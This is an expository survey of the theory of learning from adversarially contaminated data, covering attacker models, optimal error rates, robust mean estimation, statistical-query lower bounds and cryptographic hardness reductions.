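# Computational limits on learning from contaminated training data

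## What does learning from contaminated data mean?

Learning from contaminated data means training an accurate model when an attacker has corrupted part of the training set. The defender has the whole set, say a thousand emails marked spam or not spam, and may know that about 5% of it is bad, but not which 5%. The defender must still produce a filter that works on ordinary email. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s as robust statistics, mostly for tasks like estimating an average in the presence of outliers. Computer scientists took up the version with labels in the 1980s and also asked whether a defender can do as well in a reasonable amount of computing time as with unlimited time. Often the answer appears to be no, and much of the theory tries to measure the shortfall.

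Bad examples can arise without anyone intending harm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had faulty teachers and failing transmission equipment in mind. They modelled the errors as an adversary's work because real errors follow no dependable pattern, and any convenient assumption about their form would be hard to defend. The same model covers deliberate tampering, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, says can be expected in security, finance and online platforms.

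### The problem without an attacker

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. Inputs arrive independently from some distribution D, and an unknown target function c supplies the labels, so that y = c(x). The learner knows a class of functions to which c belongs (all halfspaces, for instance, where a halfspace labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on) but not c itself. It reads n examples and outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is

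error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x a fresh draw from D.

Leslie Valiant introduced this model, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. "Approximately" means that the error must be at most ε, and "probably" means that the learner may fail to achieve this with some small probability δ, since any sample can be unrepresentative. The number of examples the learner needs depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Some of the problems ahead have no labels. In those, the learner sees points from a distribution with unknown mean μ and must output a vector close to μ.

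Contamination changes the training data but not the definition of error. The poisoned spam filter is still judged on honest email. Kearns and Li explicitly do not ask the learner to "fit the noise", that is, to predict what the corrupted source will produce next. Because error is an average over D, inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to it. That is a sensible way to score a spam filter, but a model can have very low error and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some rare trigger input activates.

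### Four attackers and one sample

Suppose n = 1,000 and the contamination rate η, the fraction of training examples the attacker controls, is 0.05. Who chooses the roughly 50 bad examples, and when?

The oldest model is due to the statistician Peter Huber. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write it as a mixture

P = (1 − η)X + ηN,

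where X is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the attacker likes. The attacker may know everything about X but has to settle on N before anyone draws the sample. All 1,000 examples then come from P. About 50 of them are the attacker's (the count is random, with a standard deviation of about 7), and the other 950 or so are an honest random sample from X. Huber's attacker adds junk and cannot take anything away.

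Valiant introduced malicious noise in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), and Kearns and Li worked out much of its theory. In this model, examples arrive one at a time, and with probability 0.05 the attacker may replace an example's input and label with anything. The attacker sees all earlier examples. Kearns and Li also give it unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target function, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but it doesn't know what comes later. Unlike in Huber's model, the attacker can therefore adapt its replacements to the sample so far. Chance still determines which examples it can replace, so the remaining 950 or so of 1,000 examples are again an uncorrupted random sample.

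In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) let the attacker, rather than coin flips, determine which examples are replaced. The attacker sees all 1,000 clean examples and knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm before choosing which examples to replace and what to replace them with. The number of replacements must still follow the binomial distribution that 1,000 coin flips would give. Diakonikolas and Kane instead set a fixed maximum, here 50, and call this strong contamination. The difference between the two definitions is small.

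Being able to choose the victims is not a small difference. Imagine that 4% of all clean inputs come from some unusual region, so that about 40 of the 1,000 examples lie there. A nasty attacker can delete all 40 and still have about ten replacements to spend elsewhere, and the defender's data then contain no trace of the region. A malicious attacker's coins will hit about two of the 40, and the rest stay in the sample whatever the attacker does. (Diochnos would not call the nasty model noise at all. He reserves that word for corruption whose location the attacker does not choose, and files nasty noise under poisoning attacks.)

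The last attacker can change only the labels. In agnostic label noise, as defined in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the attacker picks a function f that disagrees with the target on at most an η fraction of inputs, and the learner receives pairs (x, f(x)). All 1,000 inputs are uncorrupted, but up to about 50 labels are wrong, and the attacker has decided in advance where in the input space the wrong ones lie. Blanc credits the model to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. In the nasty version, the attacker first sees the sample and then flips about 50 labels of its choice. Blanc cites a recent theorem that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time.

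Fifty wrong labels may not sound like much of a weapon. If they fell at random they would not be. Suppose that every label flips independently with probability η. A hypothesis with true error r then disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)r, as Diochnos derives. At η = 0.05, true errors of 10% and 20% turn into disagreement rates of 14% and 23%. Every hypothesis looks worse than it is, but the better one still looks better, and with enough data the learner can simply keep the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. (This rule is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.)

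An attacker who chooses where the errors go can make a wrong hypothesis fit the data better than the target does. Suppose a hypothesis h differs from the target on 8% of the inputs, and the attacker flips the labels on 5% of the inputs, all within that 8%. The target now disagrees with 5% of the labels and h with only 3%, so ERM ranks h above the target, and more data will not change that.

Agnostic learning in its usual form assumes no true target. Labels may be arbitrary, and the learner competes with OPT, the error of the best function in the class on the distribution that produced the data. Its goal is error at most OPT + ε, measured against the corrupted labels. In general, ε is the amount by which the learner's error may exceed its benchmark, which is zero in clean PAC learning. Blanc points out that one can instead measure error against the original target. The two errors can differ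 by a factor of two, which causes confusion when comparing theorems. If the corrupted labels are wrong on 5% of inputs and a hypothesis disagrees with them on a different 5%, the hypothesis is wrong about the target on 10%. A defender cares about error against the target, but many of the hardness theorems measure error against the corrupted labels.

### Does the learner know where inputs come from?

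Valiant's original definition requires one learner that succeeds for every distribution D, which theorists call distribution-independent or distribution-free. The alternative is to fix D in advance, commonly as the uniform distribution on strings of ±1 or as a standard Gaussian, so that the designer can tailor the algorithm to it. Diochnos adds a middle case, where a single algorithm must work for a range of distributions but not all.

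An impossibility result for distribution-independent learning needs only one bad distribution. Diochnos concedes that this distribution is often artificial, which is a long-standing complaint against the model. Impossibility results for Gaussian inputs don't have this weakness. But an algorithm designed for Gaussian inputs is not guaranteed to work on other data if it relies on exact Gaussian structure.

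A defender who knows D can also check the sample against it. The unusual region described earlier holds 4% of the inputs, so the defender expects about 40 examples there and, on finding none, can conclude that somebody removed them. Without knowing D, the defender cannot tell this sample from an untouched one drawn from a different distribution that gives the region zero probability. The defender does not need a formula for D. Blanc shows that, for his own fixed-distribution learner, a large enough batch of trustworthy unlabelled inputs will do.

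To estimate a mean from contaminated data, the defender must assume something about the clean distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which the clean distribution on the real line puts a small positive probability, say 3%, on exactly one point, and that point is the mean. With clean data, the defender can wait until some value appears twice and report it. But among 1,000 examples the value would appear about 30 times, and an attacker who can replace 50 examples can remove every copy. Theorems about robust mean estimation therefore always assume something about the clean points, for instance that they are Gaussian or that their variance is bounded.

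### Efficiency, and the gap

A learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the dimension d and in 1/ε. Reading an example takes time, so the sample size n must be polynomial too. Kearns and Li also require that the hypothesis be quick to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could meet the time limit by outputting the raw data with instructions to do the hard search later. Polynomial time is a coarse criterion, since an algorithm that takes d¹⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless at d = 1,000. Still, it separates methods that scale from methods that examine every possibility, which is the distinction that matters for this subject.

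A simple example shows why running time matters when data are contaminated. Each input is a list of d yes/no features, and the target is a conjunction, a function that is positive exactly when certain features are all "yes". With clean data, learning is easy. The learner starts with a list of all d features and strikes out any that is "no" in a positive example. But if an attacker inserts a single positive example in which every feature is "no", the learner strikes out the whole list and ends up with a rule that labels every input positive.

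The obvious repair is ERM, which tries every conjunction and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Its error is at most a constant multiple of η once the sample is large enough. As Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, the same holds for any class that is learnable from clean data, against both malicious and nasty attackers. But with d = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years.

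An information-computation gap is a difference between what unlimited computation can extract from the data and what polynomial-time algorithms can extract, or what researchers believe they can. Polynomial-time algorithms may have a larger error, tolerate a lower η, or need more examples. Kearns and Li already had separate notation for the highest malicious noise rate that any learner for a class can tolerate and the highest that a polynomial-time learner can tolerate, and they asked when the two rates are equal. The rates are equal for some classes, but Kearns and Li found a reason to doubt that they are equal for conjunctions. An efficient learner that came close to the optimal rate, and whose output was itself a conjunction, would yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover (the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible) than any known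 at the time. The argument might not apply to a learner that can output other kinds of functions.

To establish a computational gap, one has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is the standard cautionary example. In one dimension, the median is a good estimate, with error proportional to the contaminated fraction η. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately is fast, but the error can grow to the order of η√d. At η = 0.05 and d = 10,000, that is about 5 standard deviations instead of 0.05, up to constants. The Tukey median, which combines the medians along all directions, keeps the error proportional to η in any dimension, but is NP-hard to compute in general. For decades, accurate estimation in high dimensions seemed to require an intractable computation. Then Diakonikolas, Kane and four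 colleagues built a different kind of estimator that runs in polynomial time and whose error does not grow with d, which showed that the hardness was specific to the Tukey median.

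## How accurate can a learner with unlimited computing power be?

A learner's error tends to zero as the sample grows if the data is clean, but contamination makes it level off at a floor that depends on η, the fraction of examples the attacker controls. More data or computing power can't reduce the error below that floor, so an efficient algorithm should be compared with the floor rather than with zero. From here on, we use η = 0.1, which means the attacker controls about 100 of every 1,000 examples.

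### The mean of a Gaussian

Suppose the clean points come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with an unknown mean and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a Huber attacker adds junk. Diakonikolas and Kane show that some error is unavoidable by finding two Gaussians, P₁ and P₂, with different means, that the attacker can make look exactly alike. At each point, take the larger of the two densities. The resulting function max(P₁, P₂) has total mass 1 + t, where t is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event). Now place the two means so that t = η/(1 − η). Then (1 − η)(1 + t) = 1, which makes

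Y = (1 − η) · max(P₁, P₂)

a genuine probability distribution. If P₁ is the clean distribution, Y is everywhere at least (1 − η)P₁, and the part left over has mass exactly η, which the attacker can supply as junk. If P₂ is the clean one, different junk gives the same Y. A learner with infinitely many examples from Y still cannot tell which Gaussian is the clean one, and whatever it outputs is at least half the distance between the means away from one of them.

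That distance does not depend on d. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) calculates that t is about r/√(2π) for two nearby Gaussians whose means are r apart. The unavoidable error is therefore about √(π/2) · η, or 1.25η, when η is small. At η = 0.1, the exact calculation gives means 0.28 standard deviations apart and an unavoidable error of 0.14 standard deviations.

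An attacker who can also remove clean points does nearly twice as much damage. It can turn both Gaussians into their average, (P₁ + P₂)/2, which is only t/2 away from each, so t can be as large as 2η. The floor rises to 0.25. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, work out what happens for every η below one half. Up to constants, the best achievable squared error is the larger of

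d / (n(1 − 2η)) and η² log(e/(1 − 2η)).

The first term is the usual error from having a finite sample, except that replacing one example has the effect of removing two. With 100 of 1,000 examples replaced, the problem is at least as hard as one with 800 clean examples, up to a factor of two in the squared error. The second term is the error that remains however large the sample is, and it grows only logarithmically as η approaches one half. When η is one half, two different true means can produce the same data, however far apart they are.

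In one dimension, the median achieves the lower bound on error. A Huber attacker does the most damage by putting all 100 junk points far out on one side, say the right. The median of the 1,000 points is then the 500th of the 900 clean ones, which is at the 55.6th percentile of the Gaussian. Its distance from the mean is 0.14 standard deviations, exactly the lower bound.

In d dimensions the Tukey median does almost as well. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Any hyperplane through the true mean has about 450 of the 900 clean points on each side, so the true mean has depth at least 0.45, and the Tukey median, being the deepest point, has at least that too. At most 100 of the 450 or more points on either side of a hyperplane through it are junk. So at least 350 clean points,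 or 38.9% of them, lie on each side of every such hyperplane. But for a point 0.28 away from the true mean, only 38.9% of the Gaussian lies beyond it, and for a point further away, less. The Tukey median is therefore within 0.28 of the truth in any dimension, against a floor of 0.14. (The same count gives no guarantee at η = 1/3, since all the points on one side could then be junk.)

The dimension matters only because the clean points must split almost evenly along every hyperplane through the mean at once, and in high dimensions some hyperplane will split a small sample badly. When there are fewer points than dimensions, every point in the convex hull of the data has the same depth, as *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) notes, so depth cannot distinguish between them. The worst imbalance is of order √(d/n), which falls below η once n is about d/η². At η = 0.1, this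 takes 100 examples per dimension, up to a constant factor. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves that the Tukey median's error is at most a constant times the larger of √(d/n) and η, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The error is √(d/n) even with clean data, so a moderate number of outliers barely increases it. The Tukey median keeps its clean-data rate with up to about √(nd) outliers, while the coordinate-by-coordinate median keeps its rate with only about √n. For n = 1,000,000 points in d = 10,000 dimensions, these limits are 100,000 and 1,000 outliers.

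This accuracy takes a long time to compute. A learner can reach error of order η without computing the Tukey median by taking ordinary medians along a dense set of directions. Each median confines the true mean to a slab extending about 1.25η to either side of it. Diakonikolas and colleagues intersect the slabs and output the centre of a small ball that contains the intersection, which gives an error of about 1.77η for small η (0.18 at η = 0.1). But the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

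These results assume that the clean data are Gaussian. If the defender can assume only that the variance is at most 1, the minimum error is much higher. For example, suppose one distribution always gives 0, and another gives 0 with probability 0.9 and 3.16 with probability 0.1. Both have variance below 1 and their means differ by 0.316, but an attacker who controls 10% of the data can make the first look like the second. In general, the minimum error is of order √η under this assumption, and of order η√log(1/η) if the defender can assume only that the clean distribution's tails are as thin as a Gaussian's. Diakonikolas and Kane show that a learner with unlimited computing power can achieve both bounds, up to constant factors.

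### Classification with a fixed answer for each input

For classification, the natural learner with unlimited computing power is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Suppose a nasty attacker replaces 100 of 1,000 examples, so the noise rate η is 10%. The target disagrees with at most those 100, so the hypothesis that ERM picks makes at most 100 mistakes on the corrupted sample. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, explain why its true error can still be 2η. All 100 mistakes may fall on genuine examples, and the hypothesis may also be wrong on all 100 examples that the attacker removed, which the learner never sees. That makes 200 mistakes on the original clean sample. Under malicious noise, only the mistakes on the 900 remaining genuine examples matter, because those examples are still representative. ERM then errs on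 at most 100 of the 900, which is η/(1 − η), or 11.1%.

A cleverer learner cannot guarantee an error below 2η if it must give each input a fixed label. Bshouty and colleagues proved this using two possible targets that agree everywhere except at one input x*, which makes up 20% of the distribution. About 200 of the 1,000 clean examples are identically labelled copies of x*, and the attacker flips the labels of half of them. The learner then sees 100 copies marked +1 and 100 marked −1, whichever target is true. Any label it chooses for x* is wrong for one of the two targets, giving an error on 20% of all future inputs. The attacker changed only labels, so the bound also holds for label noise. It holds even when the learner knows the input distribution. As in the Gaussian argument, two possibilities produce the same data, but here they differ at only one input.

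### What randomness buys

A learner that answers +1 or −1 at x* by tossing a fresh coin each time is wrong on 10% of inputs, whichever target is true. Any other probability of answering +1 gives a higher error for one of the two targets, so η is also a lower bound on the worst-case error of randomised hypotheses. If the learner instead tossed one coin during training and kept the result, its average error would still be 10%, but half the time its hypothesis would be wrong on 20% of inputs.

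For more than two decades, nobody knew whether a learner could reduce its error from 2η to η in general. Blanc settled the question in April 2026 by finding the optimal error rate for each attacker. These rates all measure error against the original target, and a learner with enough data comes within ε of them.

| Attacker | Best with fixed labels | Best with randomised labels | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
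| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Labels only | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

Blanc defends classifiers that toss coins, such as a randomised spam filter, by arguing that a probability is often more useful than a forced verdict, as in weather forecasting, and that the coins are mostly dispensable. Unless a single input carries a lot of weight, the learner can toss the coin once for each input and fix the results. This gives an ordinary classifier with nearly the same error, because the lucky and unlucky tosses average out. Randomness matters even more when the attacker knows in advance which input the defender will have to classify. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) cites the known result that a small amount of poisoning can then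 force a deterministic learner to an error close to 1, and proves that the best excess error for randomised learners is about the square root of η times the VC dimension.

The error rate of η is easiest to explain when the attacker changes only labels. For each function c in the class, the learner computes the fraction of labels that disagree with c, which is the fraction the attacker must have changed if c is the true target. It then looks for a single hypothesis whose error against each c is at most the fraction for that c. The true target is one of these functions, and its fraction is at most about η, so the hypothesis's error against it is also at most about η.

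A randomised hypothesis of this kind always exists. If c is drawn at random from a known distribution over the class, the majority vote of that distribution disagrees with c no more often, on average, than any other labelling does, including the labels in the sample. So for every distribution over candidates, there is a hypothesis that is good enough on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single randomised hypothesis that is good enough against every candidate.

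When the attacker can replace inputs as well as labels, a learner who knows the input distribution can also check for regions that hold too many inputs. Suppose a region should hold 20% of the inputs but holds 24% of the sample, and a candidate c disagrees with 6% of the labels, all outside that region. If c is the target, the attacker must have planted at least 4% of the sample inside the region and 6% outside it, or 10% in all. Blanc proves that combining the two kinds of evidence is enough to bring the error down to η.

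A learner that doesn't know the input distribution can't guarantee an error below 3η/2. In an example with η = 10%, inputs A and B each make up 10% of the distribution, and 8,000 rare inputs make up 0.01% each. The attacker removes the examples of A, puts back 0.01% with the wrong label, and spends the rest of its budget on copies of B with the wrong label. The learner now sees B with its labels evenly split, and A looks like just another rare input. It can only guess at random on B, which adds 5% to its error. On A it predicts the wrong label it sees, which adds 10%, for a total of 15%. It can't avoid this by guessing at random on every rare input, because that would add far more error than it removed. A learner that knew A should make up 10% of the data would notice that examples were missing and guess at random on A too, for a total error of 10%.

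Blanc's learner for malicious noise has an error rate of at most 15% in the same setting. It makes at most 50 mistakes on the 900 surviving examples and at most 100 on those the attacker removed.

ERM is optimal against all these attackers among deterministic learners, but once randomisation is allowed, the best learner depends on the attacker. Blanc shows that no single algorithm attains both the malicious rate and the labels-only rate. Randomised learners also need more complicated hypotheses to reach the optimal rates, since random mixtures of single functions from the class cannot reach any of them. The malicious-noise learner instead outputs a random mixture of majority votes, each over seven functions from the class.

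### Efficient, if ERM is free

Three of the four rates come with algorithms that Blanc calls efficient given an ERM oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that returns the best-fitting function in the class in a single step. The same learner handles malicious noise and nasty noise with unknown inputs, and it makes on the order of 1/ε calls to the oracle. In each round, the oracle finds the candidate target against which the current hypothesis does worst, and the learner mixes that candidate into the hypothesis. The labels-only learner needs on the order of 1/ε² calls. For nasty noise with known inputs, Blanc gave only an exhaustive search and left finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem. Klivans and colleagues supplied such an algorithm in September 2026.

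These results show that improving ERM's error to the optimal one takes little more than running ERM repeatedly, but they leave open whether ERM itself can be run efficiently. For conjunctions, the obvious way to run it is to try every conjunction, and for halfspaces ERM is NP-hard in the worst case. Bshouty and colleagues warned in 1999 that their own general-purpose learner might not be efficient. An algorithm that calls ERM 100 times runs in polynomial time only if each call does, so for now the rates in the table describe how much accuracy the data allow with unlimited computing power.

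## How can one show that no efficient algorithm will do?

Nobody knows how to rule out every efficient algorithm for the problems in this subject, so researchers prove one of two weaker kinds of result. They can limit what an algorithm may do with the data and prove that every algorithm within those limits is slow. Or they can allow any algorithm and prove that a fast one would also efficiently solve another problem that people have tried hard to solve efficiently and failed.

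### Algorithms that see only averages

The usual limit comes from Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm never sees an example. It submits a query, which is a function q that gives every example a number between −1 and 1, along with a tolerance γ. An oracle then returns some number within γ of the average of q over the data distribution. In the spam problem, q might be 1 for an email that contains the word "invoice" and has the label spam, and 0 for all other email. If 12% of email fits that description and γ is 0.01, the oracle can return anything from 0.11 to 0.13. (In proofs of hardness, it returns whichever of these numbers is least informative.)

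Anyone with a sample of real data can simulate the oracle by averaging q over it. The average of n independent values between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/√n, which equals γ when n = 1/γ². A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires about 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.001 about a million, up to a factor that depends on the desired confidence. Many queries can share one sample with little extra data. An SQ algorithm counts as efficient if the number of queries and 1/γ are both polynomial and each q is quick to compute.

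Kearns designed the SQ model to tolerate noise, not to prove hardness. Any query q is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part proportional to it. Random label flips at rate η don't change the average of the first part and multiply the average of the second by 1 − 2η, so the learner can correct the second average by dividing it by 1 − 2η (0.9 if η = 0.05). Every efficient SQ algorithm therefore also works on data with randomly flipped labels. An attacker who replaces 5% of the examples is harder to correct for, since this can move the average of q by as much as 0.1 in a direction the learner doesn't know. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) cites a theorem that efficient SQ learning is also possible under malicious noise, but only at rates η up to roughly the learner's target error ε.

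A lower bound for SQ algorithms is informative because the SQ model covers most of the methods people use. Each step of gradient descent, for instance, needs the average gradient over the data, which takes 1,000 queries for a model with 1,000 weights. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, list many others, including expectation-maximisation, k-means, principal component analysis, simulated annealing and the standard methods of convex optimisation. The polynomial-time estimator that disproved the supposed hardness of robust mean estimation also fits the model. Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination for exact equations in modular arithmetic.

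### Many candidates that look alike

Gaussian elimination matters because of parity functions, which Kearns gave as an example of a class that SQ algorithms cannot learn. Each input is a list of d coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and a parity function multiplies the coordinates in some secret subset. There are 2^d subsets, so there are 2^d parities. Any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs. For example, with d = 3, x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ agree when x₂ = x₃, which is true of four of the eight inputs.

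Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the learner must find which parity produced the labels. It picks a function h with values between −1 and 1 and asks for the average of y·h(x). (The part of a query that ignores the label doesn't help, because its average is the same for every parity.) Picture the 2^d parities as perpendicular axes and h as an arrow of length at most 1, whose component along each axis is the average for that parity. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the components add up to at most 1, so at most 1/γ² of them can be larger than γ. For every other parity, 0 is an acceptable answer. The oracle can therefore always return 0, so that each query rules out at most 1/γ² parities. With d = 100 and γ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

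The SQ dimension of a class measures how many such candidates it contains. It is the largest number s for which the class has s functions whose pairwise correlations (the averages of f(x)f′(x)) are all at most 1/s in absolute value. In 1994 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that an SQ learner whose tolerances are never smaller than γ needs at least (sγ² − 1)/2 queries. For parities, s is 2^d. The bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, and Kearns remarks that his own proof for parities also uses "no unproven complexity assumptions".

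An SQ lower bound applies only to SQ algorithms, however, and other algorithms can sometimes do better. No SQ algorithm can learn parities efficiently, but Gaussian elimination can if the labels are clean, because each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. It can find a parity on 100 coordinates from about 110 clean examples in a fraction of a second. A few wrong labels are enough to ruin its answer, and Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn parities when the labels contain random errors.

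### A secret direction

Parities are a rather special class, and problems about means and covariances have no labels. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives a family of distributions that can be used to prove statistical query lower bounds for Gaussian data, as parities are used for labelled strings.

To draw a point from one of these distributions, start with a standard Gaussian point in d dimensions. Remove its component along a secret unit vector v, and put in its place a random number from some one-dimensional distribution A. The resulting distribution, P_v, looks like A along v and like a Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Its density is

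P_v(x) = G(x) · A(v·x)/G(v·x),

where G is the standard Gaussian density, in d dimensions or in one as the argument requires. The learner may know A, so the only thing left to find is v.

In problems about contaminated data, the attacker shapes A. Suppose the clean data have mean 0.2 along v, and the attacker controls 10% of the sample and places those points around −1.8. The overall mean along v is then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, the same as in every other direction, so averages of the coordinates do not reveal v. The variance still does, because it is 1.36 along v and 1 elsewhere. A cleverer attacker would also match the variance to that of the other directions, then the third moment (the average of t³), and so on.

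The technique is called moment matching. A distribution can match several moments of a Gaussian and still look very different from one. For example, let A be an even mixture of two narrow Gaussians, centred at 0.95 and −0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.32. Its mean is 0, its variance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and its third moment is 0, as for a standard Gaussian. Its fourth moment is 1.38 instead of 3. A therefore matches the first m = 3 moments, but a plot of the data along v would show two separate humps.

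Finding v is easy if one of A's low-degree moments differs from the Gaussian's. As *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) notes, a learner can estimate all the moments of degree m + 1 and use them to find v, which takes roughly d^(m+1) examples and about as much time. Whether an SQ algorithm can do much better depends on how similar P_v and P_v′ are for two different directions v and v′.

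The relevant measure is the correlation of two distributions relative to the Gaussian,

∫ P_v(x) P_v′(x)/G(x) dx − 1,

which is 0 for distributions that are uncorrelated in this sense. To calculate it, Diakonikolas and colleagues expand the ratio of A to the Gaussian in Hermite polynomials:

A(t)/G(t) = 1 + a₁h₁(t) + a₂h₂(t) + a₃h₃(t) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t, scaled so that each has variance 1 when t is Gaussian, and the later ones continue the pattern. When t is Gaussian, they all average to 0 and no two are correlated. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of hᵢ(t) when t comes from A. It depends only on the first i moments of A, so it is 0 if these match the Gaussian's. Matching m moments therefore removes the first m terms after the 1. The squares of the remaining coefficients add up to χ², the chi-squared distance between A and the Gaussian, which is about 0.84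 for the two humps.

Now compare two directions. If x is a standard Gaussian point, v·x and v′·x are Gaussian numbers with correlation v·v′, and it is a standard fact that the correlation between hᵢ(v·x) and hᵢ(v′·x) is (v·v′)ⁱ. The correlation between P_v and P_v′ is then the sum of aᵢ²(v·v′)ⁱ over all i above m, which is at most

|v·v′|^(m+1) · χ².

Projecting the data onto v′ instead of v blurs A with a lot of Gaussian noise, which destroys its fine features first. The coarse features of A already match those of a Gaussian, so the blurred distribution is almost Gaussian. If v·v′ is 0.1 and m is 3, the correlation is at most 0.0001 times χ².

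High-dimensional space contains very many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random unit vectors v and v′ in d dimensions typically have |v·v′| around 1/√d. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there is a set of directions whose size is exponential in d^c and in which every pair has |v·v′| below about d^(c−1/2). The distributions P_v for these directions play the same role as the parities.

Feldman and colleagues had already extended the SQ dimension to problems without labels. Suppose there are s candidate distributions, any two have correlation at most ρ, each has correlation at most β with itself, and no single answer is right for two of them. Then an SQ algorithm needs at least about sρ/β queries, unless some query has a tolerance finer than √(2ρ). For the hidden-direction family β is χ², and ρ is the bound just derived. Putting these together, Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude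 that an SQ algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in a power of d or use a tolerance of about

γ = d^(−(m+1)(1/4 − c/2)) · √χ²

or finer. By the 1/γ² rule, that tolerance costs about d^((m+1)(1/2 − c))/χ² examples, which for small c is close to d^((m+1)/2).

In the two-hump example with d = 1,000,000 dimensions, two random directions have a product v·v′ of about 0.001, and a standard bound shows that there are 10⁴³ directions whose pairwise products are all below 0.02. The correlations are then at most 0.02⁴ × 0.84, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. An SQ algorithm needs either some 10³⁶ queries or a tolerance finer than 0.0005, which requires about 3.7 million examples. A learner with unlimited time and the list of 10⁴³ candidate directions would need only a few hundred examples, because it could compute how well each direction explains them.

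The learner that tries every direction is an SQ algorithm, since it can check each one with a coarse query. SQ lower bounds therefore allow learning from few examples, but show that an SQ algorithm needs a huge number of steps to do it. As long as m is fixed, the shortfall is only polynomial, because estimating all moments of degree m + 1 still takes polynomial time. To prove that every SQ algorithm takes more than polynomial time, one has to build an A that matches more and more moments as the problem grows. Diakonikolas and colleagues did this for the mean of a contaminated Gaussian, among other problems.

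Their original theorem also required χ² to be finite, which rules out an A that puts positive probability on single points. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, proved a near-optimal bound from moment matching alone. The original proof also did not cover the sum-of-squares method, a powerful hierarchy of ever larger convex programs. According to *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024), moderate levels of this hierarchy fail on the same construction with fewer than about d^((m+1)/2) examples, the same threshold as for SQ algorithms.

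### Hardness borrowed from another problem

A reduction puts no limits on the algorithm. It is a procedure that turns any solver for one problem into a solver for another. To show that a learning problem is hard, one starts from a problem that people already believe to be hard and converts its instances, quickly, into training sets, in such a way that a good hypothesis for the training set gives away the answer to the original problem. An efficient learner would then yield an efficient algorithm for the problem that people believe to be hard. (It is easy to get the direction backwards. Converting training sets into instances of a hard problem would show only that learning is no harder than that problem.)

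A sample is random, so the natural starting point is a problem whose random instances seem hard. The one that appears most often in this subject is learning with errors (LWE), which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A small instance from Wallden's *Lecture 17*, part of a course that covers post-quantum cryptography, has four unknown whole numbers and arithmetic modulo 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1:

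14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8

13s₁ + 14s₂ + 14s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 16

6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + s₄ ≈ 3

9s₁ + 5s₂ + 9s₃ + 6s₄ ≈ 9

The secret (0, 13, 9, 11) fits because it makes the left sides 7, 0, 3 and 8, each within 1 of the right side (0 and 16 are neighbours modulo 17). Other secrets also fit these four equations, but further equations would eliminate them.

If the equations were exact, Gaussian elimination would solve them. With errors it fails, because it works by adding multiples of equations to one another. Multiplying an equation by 5 turns an error of 1 into an error of 5, and after a few such steps the error can be anything from 0 to 16. In ordinary arithmetic one could instead use least squares, which averages the errors away, but that does not work when numbers wrap around at 17. A computer can still try all 83,521 possible secrets in this example. With 500 unknowns there would be more than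 10⁶⁰⁰. (Modulo 2, the problem is that of learning a parity from noisy labels.)

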